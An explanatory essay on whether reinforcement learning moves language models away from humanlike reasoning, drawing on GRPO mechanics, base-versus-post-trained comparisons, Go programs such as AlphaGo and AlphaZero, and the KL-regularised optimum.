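# Does Reinforcement Learning Make Language Models Think Less Like Humans?

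## What the question means and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing, most of it by people, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Most developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes the model's outputs more or less likely according to the reward they receive. In mathematics and programming, that reward often depends only on the result. A program compares the model's final number with the correct one, so a textbook derivation and a method no teacher has ever used receive the same reward if both reach the right number. The question is whether a model that began by imitating human writing still solves problems in human ways after millions of such rewards.

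### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training starts with pretraining on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, drawn largely from web pages and scientific PDFs. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. All later training starts from the model's human prior, the probabilities it learned from human writing.

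All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers token by token.

Many developers follow this with RL from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and RL then raises the probability of answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, trains on the comparisons without a reward model. RLHF suits requests with no definitive answer. Lambert's *Lecture 5*, from a course on post-training, gives the example of explaining opportunity cost in economics.

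Human judgement supplies the reward in RLHF, but that does not make the model behave like a human. People may want an assistant to be patient and thorough while their own replies to the same question are short, informal or incomplete. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of favouring preferred answers, using answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. They trained some models on all the answers equally and others with extra weight on the popular ones. The second group assigned lower probability to human answers it had not seen. Extra weight on unpopular answers also lowered this probability, so the loss came from favouring some human answers over others, regardless of popularity.

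Outcome-based RL replaces the human judge with a check of the final result, so many researchers call it RL with verifiable rewards. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and receives a reward of 1 if the extracted answer is 77. For code, the check is a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a model it trained by RL directly from a base model, without SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says the team left out human examples because imitation caps a model at the level of its examples and prevents the discovery of "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational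 Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Models trained this way write a long chain of thought, the text that leads up to the answer, and researchers call them reasoning models.

### One problem, one training step

The 2025 AIME included this problem: how many pairs of integers (x, y), each between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? A good student factors the left side into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. The pair (0, 0) appears in both counts, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

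In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached 117 in about 4% of its attempts. An RL step here could run as follows under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1-Zero.

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the problem. R1-Zero's training used 16 per question. With a 4% success rate, suppose that one attempt ends in 117 and fifteen do not.
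2. The checker gives the correct attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0. The group's average reward is 0.0625, with a standard deviation of about 0.242.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87. Each wrong one gets about −0.26.
4. Every token in an attempt inherits that attempt's advantage. The update makes each token of the correct attempt more probable in its context, and each token of the wrong attempts slightly less probable.

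The algorithm caps the credit it gives for moving any token's probability in one update. Many recipes also penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model. The updated model then writes new attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step.

The advantage calculation ignores the method used. An attempt that factored the equation and one that tested all 40,401 pairs would receive the same advantage for reaching 117. The calculation also doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. If an attempt reaches 117 after a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely along with the factoring. An attempt that factors perfectly but misses the double count and answers 118 has all its tokens made less likely, including those in the correct steps.

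The step can also only work on what the model already writes. If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a 4% success rate, this happens in roughly half of all groups. When Clay and colleagues trained the model with a right-or-wrong reward, its success on this problem rose only to about 10%. A copy that they had first fine-tuned on the correct solution started at 27% and reached 86%. The human prior therefore strongly limits what this kind of RL can find, at least early on. To study whether long training can get past that limit, researchers rely partly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

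### What "humanlike" can describe

People who disagree about whether a model is humanlike are often talking about different properties. "Humanlike" can describe the answers a model gives, the steps it takes to reach them, the concepts it uses, or the goals it pursues.

Answers are the easiest to measure. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and calculated how much probability a model gives to each participant's actual response. In one transcript, the participant has to judge whether compound words exist, and rejects "seaplane". A model that is humanlike in this sense has to give that mistake some probability. Perfect accuracy on a task where people regularly make mistakes therefore makes a model less humanlike. This kind of resemblance, behavioural human-likeness,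 has little to do with how good the model is.

Steps are the operations that lead from a question to an answer, such as factoring an equation or trying every pair. We can look for a model's steps in its chain of thought or in its internal computation, and the two may not agree.

Concepts are the distinctions that a model's internal states encode, whether or not the model uses them in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity. In every model, the probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with or without a negation. Several of the base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. Those models already encoded the distinction between true and false before post-training, which changed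 how they used it. The answers alone would have suggested that post-training taught the models a new concept.

Goals are the outcomes that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. They can vary independently of everything described above. For example, a system may write a bizarre proof to fulfil an ordinary request, or use a fluent, familiar argument to pursue an aim that the user would reject.

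A small sum shows how one system can be humanlike in one sense and not in another. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the company examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95, as a person would. If someone asks how it got there, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inside the network, though, one path of computation estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine. The answer is human and so is the explanation, but the steps are not the ones the explanation describes. (Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.)

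Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide. Training on text prediction could produce this mismatch without any reward for correct results, so an unfamiliar mechanism in a finished model is not by itself evidence that RL produced it.

### Comparing a model with its own base

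The fair test is to compare a base model with its own post-trained version. The two share an architecture, a size and a pretraining history, so any difference between them must come from something that happened after pretraining. Comparing a finished model with human participants measures how far apart they are but doesn't show which stage of training caused the difference, and comparing two unrelated models also reflects differences in their training data. Binz and colleagues score each post-trained model against its own base.

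Released models make the comparison harder, partly because post-training combines several methods. DeepSeek's main R1 model, unlike R1-Zero, went through SFT on conversational examples, RL with an added reward for keeping to one language, more SFT, and then RL with a mixture of correctness checks and preference scores. Lambert describes the clean division between RLHF and verifiable rewards as a teaching device that is rare in practice. A difference between a base model and its final version may therefore not come from RL at all. Laubrock had versions of two models from each stage, and found that a change in how they judged whether a text was by a human or an AI arose during SFT.

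Base models are no longer trained only on human text. Many developers now add a midtraining stage on selected data between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, some of which Ettinger and colleagues generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Because o4-mini is a reasoning model, Olmo 3 had, before its own RL began, already learned to imitate text from a model that another company trained with RL.

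The word "wait" shows how easily this misleads. During R1-Zero's training, the word suddenly became more frequent in the model's reflections, and Guo and colleagues presented this "aha moment" as a sign that RL had led the model to develop advanced strategies by itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) then reported that DeepSeek's base model, when given 500 mathematics questions, already wrote "wait" and "aha" before any RL. Guo and colleagues note that some web pages in the base model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

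*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) follows the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 RL runs starting from base models that almost never wrote it, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the recorded chains of thought of other models. In Olmo 3, its frequency rose from 0.04 occurrences per thousand tokens after pretraining to about 4 after midtraining. RL directly from the finished base model then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13, amplifying a habit the model already had. These comparisons show at which stage of training the models picked up the word, though not which documents were responsible. They are enough to rule out the word's frequency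 as evidence that RL invents ways of reasoning.

The right base model is often unavailable. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size in 2025, has no released base, and that the leading open studies of outcome-based RL had relied on models with undisclosed pretraining data. Even a published base can be the wrong one. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 model versions at matched stages, reports an example from the InternLM2 family. The fine-tuned version derives from InternLM2-Base, not from the model released as InternLM2-7B, which had received additional pretraining.

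The cleanest evidence available comes from RL-Zero models, which are trained with RL directly from a base model. Olmo 3 has a set of these, with all the data public and the RL problems filtered to remove overlap with earlier training data. They isolate the effect of RL on the Olmo 3 base model, but they can't show what RL would do to a model trained only on human writing. They may understate that effect, since the base model could already have picked up some of the changes RL causes by training on another model's reasoning.

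People disagree about what such comparisons will find. Anthropic's *persona selection model* holds that an AI assistant remains based on humanlike characters learned in pretraining, which implies that reward mainly selects among human patterns. The opposing view is that rewarding only results will, with enough training, replace those patterns with whatever methods score best.

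## Use game programs as the reference case

Much of the support for the idea that reward eventually displaces human patterns comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory by placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Between 2015 and 2017, the London company DeepMind built one Go program that began by imitating people and another that was trained without any human games. Comparing them gave an early measurement of how RL affects human-like habits in a program.

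### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

AlphaGo's training began with imitation, as a language model's does. One neural network, the policy network, learned to predict expert human moves from 30 million positions (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). DeepMind then had versions of the program play each other and used RL to favour the moves that led to wins. Self-play also supplied the training data for a second network, the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. During a match, Monte Carlo tree search played out possible continuations, using the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions.

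The search can end up preferring a move that the policy network rates as very unlikely. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule for AlphaGo's successor, which is almost identical to AlphaGo's own. Each simulation follows the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, and U is an exploration bonus:

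U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations run from the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose one move has a probability of 30% and another 1 in 10,000. At first the likely move's bonus is 3,000 times as large as the other's. After 10,000 simulations, half of them spent on the likely move, its bonus has shrunk to 0.006c, while the untried move's bonus has grown to 0.01c. If the two moves otherwise look equal, the search now tries the unlikely one. If the results are good, that move's Q rises and the search returns to the move.

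In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game resembled a familiar shape but sat further from the edge than usual. One commentator took it for a mistake, and Lee needed nearly fifteen minutes to reply. David Silver, who led the project, later looked up the program's calculations and described them to Wired (*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37*, 2016). AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would play the move, but played it because of what it had learned from self-play. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the program must have learned the move's value during self-play, and that another training run might never have explored such moves.

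Move 37 therefore came from a system that had started by imitating humans and could still estimate how unusual its choice was. But the low probability alone doesn't make the move inhuman. DeepMind's statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, gives the same 1 in 10,000 estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won.

Later Go programs make move 37 look less unusual. In the comments on *what was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, reports that a recent KataGo network, trained on enormous numbers of self-play games, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. By the later programs' evaluation, the move barely changed the balance of the game, and AlphaGo had other moves about as good. The developer thinks the move came from intuition about the whole board and sees it as on a continuum with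 the surprising moves of top professionals.

### Training with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero, the successor, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. In each position, its single network proposed moves, and a search of 1,600 simulations improved on the proposal. Training then adjusted the network to choose moves more like the search's and to predict the game's result. The improved network guided the next round of searches.

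Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from the KGS online Go server. They tested both networks on a separate set of professional games, counting how often each network's top choice matched the professional's move. They also measured each network's error in predicting the winner.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error on game winners |
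|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks of layers | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played Go worse. AlphaGo Zero, which paired the self-taught network with search, overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

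A network that had never seen a human game still ranked the professional's move first about half the time, only 5.3 percentage points less often than one trained on human games. Much of human Go style is apparently what the game itself rewards. The larger network trained for over ten times as long as the smaller one and agreed with professionals slightly more often. Its size may explain the increase, but longer training didn't steadily reduce agreement with professionals. Agreement is a coarse measure because it counts a bizarre move and a reasonable alternative as the same miss.

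The self-taught network played less like professionals, but it was better at predicting the winner from positions in human games. Silver and colleagues say the opposite in their main text, but their results table shows that the self-taught network predicted better, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) interprets their training curves the same way.

AlphaGo Zero's progress resembled a human player's in some respects. After three hours of training it tried to capture stones like a beginner, and by 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals had used for years, then came to prefer variations they had never seen. But it was slow to learn ladders, the long capturing sequences that human players study early.

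Starting from human games clearly didn't limit AlphaGo Master to human strength. Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also relied on hand-designed inputs, so we can't tell from that score how much its human start held it back.

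### Human concepts inside AlphaZero, and unfamiliar ones

A program's moves reveal little about the concepts behind them, so researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, which applied the self-play method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether human chess concepts could be read from the program's network. Some of the concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as threats and the mobility of pieces, came from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine.

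For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new positions. They repeated this at every layer and at many points in training, and compared the results with probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. Many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became detectable, usually within the first half of the network's layers. Since AlphaZero had seen no human games, it must have learned these distinctions through play. In a preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also found that AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on the value of the pieces early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

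Some of the resemblance then faded. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero during training, then harder. Stockfish's count of material became less predictable from AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 steps. AlphaZero may have replaced the human versions of these concepts with its own, or stored them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probes also do not show that AlphaZero used a concept to choose its moves.

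Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts outside human play. They took positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of moves to others, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line. Each such direction was a candidate concept. They then applied two filters:

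- **Teachability.** Studying example positions had to help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right move in new positions with the same concept. In the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The concept had to be easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed a further 27.1% of those left.

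Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then attempted puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The preprint reports the share of puzzles in which each player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before teaching and 24 out of 52 after, a real improvement on a small test. Every player received the teaching, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much of the improvement came from practice or from easier puzzles in the second round.

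One puzzle shows what an unfamiliar concept can look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it to the same square. Human players know this trick, but in one line of AlphaZero's analysis, the weakness created by the pawn advance justified White giving up the queen for two lesser pieces and continuing to develop quietly. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero combines familiar ideas without the rules of thumb that people use to judge when each idea is relevant. If so, even its strange plans consist largely of ideas that an expert can learn.

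### Human players moved towards the programs

Professionals soon began copying the new style. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes them trying AlphaGo's early corner invasions in tournaments, although no one fully understood why the moves worked. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes later research showing that the quality of professionals' decisions was stable until a strong open program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Korean players without access to such programs during military service did not improve significantly. Shin and colleagues also found that, after the programs arrived, more novel play was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they found a marked increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021.

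KataGo's developer thinks the programs improved people's play mainly by giving them fast, reliable feedback on mistakes, rather than moves to copy, since a small advantage in the opening matters little in a game between humans.

These changes complicate any measurement of human-likeness. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of games, human moves increasingly matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise after 2017. The program looks more human when compared with recent games than with old ones, even though its network is the same. A figure such as the 49% above therefore measures the program's similarity to players of a particular period.

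### Strong programs with unhuman weaknesses

A program can be stronger than every human and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. In 2022 researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat the Go program KataGo. An early version exploited the scoring rules. Human players agree at the end of a game which stranded stones are dead and remove them, but KataGo had trained under computer rules that count them. One of the researchers conceded that this attack would not win under typical human rules.

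A later version of the adversary also won under ordinary rules. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it, because KataGo did not detect the danger. The adversary was otherwise a poor player that amateurs could beat, and people learned to use its trick. Developers then trained KataGo on such positions. This blocked the known attacks, but researchers trained new adversaries that beat the repaired programs. KataGo's evaluations had been reliable in the kinds of games it played against itself, which rarely included such rings.

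Recent games against humans suggest a less extreme weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. In Lantz's *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse notes that another leading program, FineArt, wins roughly 90% of casual games against professionals at that handicap. KataGo played without its mode for handicap games and without computing during Shin's turns, so the result doesn't show that people have caught up.

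Morse thought Shin calculated concrete sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo was far better at judging which resulting positions to prefer. KataGo's developer similarly says that top professionals occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp fights, but never outplay them through better overall judgement. This is the reverse of the usual view that machines rely on calculation and humans on intuition.

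### What carries over to language models

AlphaGo is a closer parallel to a language model than AlphaGo Zero is, because AlphaGo began with human examples. AlphaGo and Master show that starting from human examples does not limit a system to human strategies. But Go programs had advantages that outcome-based RL on language usually lacks.

The first is exact search over a small set of choices. AlphaGo Zero chose among 362 outputs at each turn, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a game could last at most 722 moves. The rules of Go let the program simulate any continuation and score the final position without error. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, and few real tasks have a simulator for working out how an unfinished argument will turn out.

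The search also favors neglected moves, because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing. Standard GRPO learns only from attempts that the model happens to write. If a model uses some method once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.16% chance of including it. If the method needs two such unlikely choices in a row, it appears about once in 100 million attempts.

Games also provide more feedback. R1-Zero's published training settings imply about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Yet each R1-Zero attempt earned a single reward, which the algorithm spread over all its tokens, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network received a separate target for every position it trained on, showing which moves the search ranked highest. Self-play provides an opponent of similar strength for as long as the computers run, but a language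 model needs a supply of checkable problems that it can solve at least sometimes.

A last difference is how much a system must know before it can learn from reward. In the comments on *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, one reader points to AlphaZero as proof that RL can create new abilities. The reader argues that in theory RL could even teach mathematics to an untrained language model, but in practice correct answers would be far too rare. The author tentatively replies that board games don't require a system to learn complex representations of the world before it can learn strategy. The author admits that this explanation works less well for AlphaStar, which succeeded at the video game StarCraft.

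The chess probes show that AlphaZero developed concepts from nothing. It could do so because even random play produces a winner. But random text is almost never a correct proof or a working program, so language models begin RL with human words and concepts.

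## Calculate how far reward can pull a model from human text

For a language model to work in new ways, reward has to shift probability away from human methods. A short formula describes the model once further training can't improve it. The formula shows the tradeoff between how likely a method was before RL, how often it succeeds, and how heavily training penalizes drift from the starting model.

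### The formula and a worked example

In the standard version of the problem, a model earns reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the objective as:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

x is a prompt and y is a complete answer. π is the model in training, which gives every possible answer a probability, and π_ref is the frozen copy, usually the model as it stood before RL. r(x, y) is the reward, and E means the average over the answers that the model writes. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the same answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model favours answers that the copy rarely gives. β sets how heavily this drift is penalised.

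The model that maximizes J is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r / β), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r / β, and then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, so the new probabilities add up to 1. We can show that this solution is the best one by rewriting the objective for a given prompt as J = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so J is highest there.

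Suppose a model can solve a type of problem by a textbook route, an alternative route or a rare route. It can choose among them but can't change how often each one works, so each route's average reward is its success rate. At β = 0.1, the multipliers are e⁵ ≈ 148 for the textbook route, e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for the alternative and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 for the rare route. Multiplying these by the old probabilities gives 133.6, 297.8 and 2.2, and dividing each result by their sum, 433.6, gives the new probabilities.

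| Route | Before RL | Success rate | After RL, β = 0.1 | After RL, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 90% | 50% | 30.8% | 0.00001% |
| Alternative | 9.99% | 80% | 68.7% | 4.3% |
| Rare | 0.01% | 100% | 0.5% | 95.7% |

With the stronger penalty (β = 0.1), the model mostly switches to the alternative, a method it already used a tenth of the time. With the weaker one (β = 0.02), it nearly abandons both familiar methods for one it had used once in 10,000 attempts. This rare method overtakes the alternative when β falls below about 0.029. The change is abrupt because training multiplies the rare method's odds against the alternative, initially 1 to 999, by exp(0.2 / β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.02.

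The result changes if the model can learn to avoid its mistakes on the textbook route. The reward then applies to individual answers, each either right or wrong. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the right ones keep their original proportions to one another. Correct answers by the textbook route originally made up 0.45 of all attempts (0.90 × 0.5), those by the alternative 0.08 and those by the rare route 0.0001. After these shares are rescaled to sum to 1, the model is always right and uses the textbook route 85% of the time and the rare one 0.02%.

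A theorem in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) covers both cases. With right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, policy-gradient RL, the family that includes GRPO, converges on the always-correct model closest in KL to the starting point. The proof assumes an idealized set of possible models, so real training tends toward this result but isn't guaranteed to reach it. The closest always-correct model keeps a human method if practice can make it fully reliable, but has to abandon it if some failure rate remains however much the model practices.

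### A rare route has to appear before reward can favour it

The formula assumes that training has in effect tried every answer, but real training samples only a few. As in the comparison with Go, a group of 16 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of including a method this rare.

Clay and colleagues measured this obstacle with a simpler target than a mathematics problem. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation and varied how likely the quotation was before training. With a right-or-wrong reward, Qwen3-1.7B's rate of producing the quotation rose from 0.48% to only 10%. When fine-tuning had first raised that rate to 14%, the same model reached 98.7%. Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.31% to 0.71% without fine-tuning, and from 8% to 92.5% with it. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and still never produced it afterwards.

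Partial credit helped with some of these failures. When the reward depended on how closely the output resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On the AIME problem described earlier, right-or-wrong rewards left the model at about 10%, but rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Its solutions combined partial steps into valid paths that differed from the reference solution. But Clay and colleagues could reward the useful steps only because they knew them in advance, which is harder when nobody knows the method yet. Partial credit also failed to restore correct final answers in a version of the model that they had deliberately trained away from the solution.

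Many recipes for training reasoning models now drop the penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 omits it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty when they trained agents to work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

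In the first version of the example, with success rates fixed, setting β to zero would send all the probability to the rare route, however unlikely it was at the start. In practice, the model still learns only from its own samples, and most algorithms cap each update. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Path Not Taken* that this cap bounds the KL change in each small step even at β = 0, an effect they call an implicit leash. The bound applies to each step separately, so it slows drift but doesn't limit the total over thousands of steps.

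### How far model outputs have drifted

In the experiments so far, RL has moved models less than SFT has. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of Qwen3-14B-Base trained on the same mathematics questions. One copy received RL with a reward for correct answers. Others learned through SFT to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, either with or without its long chains of thought. The drift figures compare the RL copy with the SFT copy trained without the long chains of thought.

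| Measure | RL | SFT on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the base model, mathematics | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL from the base model, following instructions | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average shift in a token's rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| Average score on four mathematics tests (base model: 27.7%) | 53.8% | 32.3% |

The RL copy improved more and drifted less. In an example about the weights of imaginary creatures, 15 tokens of its answer had a different rank under the base model, compared with 390 for an SFT model. These counts exaggerate the difference if the SFT answer was longer. The shifted words in the SFT answer also include many like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The SFT copies were imitating another language model, so their larger drift doesn't show that imitating people would move a model further than RL does.

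Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, without a KL penalty. As RL improved the new skill, scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly flat, while SFT reached similar skill but lost old abilities. The KL distance from the original model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. People often cite only the first figure. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL drifted and forgot less than SFT, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52.

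RL's drift seems to be small because the model trains on text it generates itself. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task, and those that trained on the model's own newly generated answers stayed closer to the original model, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers. In the image experiment, they could calculate the correct labelling closest to the original model's behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. So RL stays close to human text partly because it starts by sampling from a model of human text, and nothing in the reward itself favours human methods.

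A model can drift little from its base model on average and still perform very differently. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions, token by token, on the RL models' own answers. The predictions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL, a conservative recipe, and at more than 83% for DAPO, a recipe without a KL penalty. The team then had the base model answer the 2024 AIME, replacing its token with the RL model's choice only where their predictions clearly differed. For DAPO, an average of 280 replacements, 7.8% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Inserting about 173 of the base model's tokens into an RL answer lowered accuracy back to about 8%.

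Most of these decisive tokens were already plausible under the base model. Where the two models' predictions clearly differed, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. The replaced words often looked interchangeable to a human reader. This suggests that RL mostly steered these models between continuations that were already plausible under the prior they learned from human text.

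However, a route can be rare even if none of its steps is. A sequence of four choices, each with a probability of 10%, occurs once in 10,000 attempts, as often as the rare route above. KL also adds up over an answer, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a thousand tokens. The near-total switch to the rare route at β = 0.02 required only about 8.7. A model can therefore change its method while most of its token predictions stay the same. Comparing whole solutions, including with pass@k, tests for such a change more directly.

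### What changes in the weights can tell us

Early measurements of models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, suggested that RL changes few of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL left 70–95% of the weights unchanged across seven algorithms and ten models. Zhu and colleagues later used a more careful test on newer models and found that RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the figures were 68.3% under RL and 18.8% under SFT.

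Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits, so a small enough update doesn't change the stored number. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by making the updates larger. The number of unchanged weights is therefore a poor measure of how much of the network RL leaves unaffected.

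A sturdier finding, from Zhu and colleagues, is that RL barely rotated the strongest principal directions of the model's weight matrices, while SFT rotated them substantially. These are the directions in which a matrix stretches its inputs most, and they account for much of its effect. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* puts the rotation at roughly 5 degrees for RL and 50 for SFT. RL runs from the same starting model also tended to change the same regions of the network, even with different data and algorithms. When the researchers scrambled the structure of particular layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance, so pretraining apparently shapes where RL makes its changes.

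This is consistent with RL adjusting a mostly intact human prior, but it can't show how much the model's behaviour has changed. In the image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of weight change explained only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting. Huan and colleagues also warn that large weight changes can leave outputs unchanged, and that subtle ones can considerably shift a model's internal activity.

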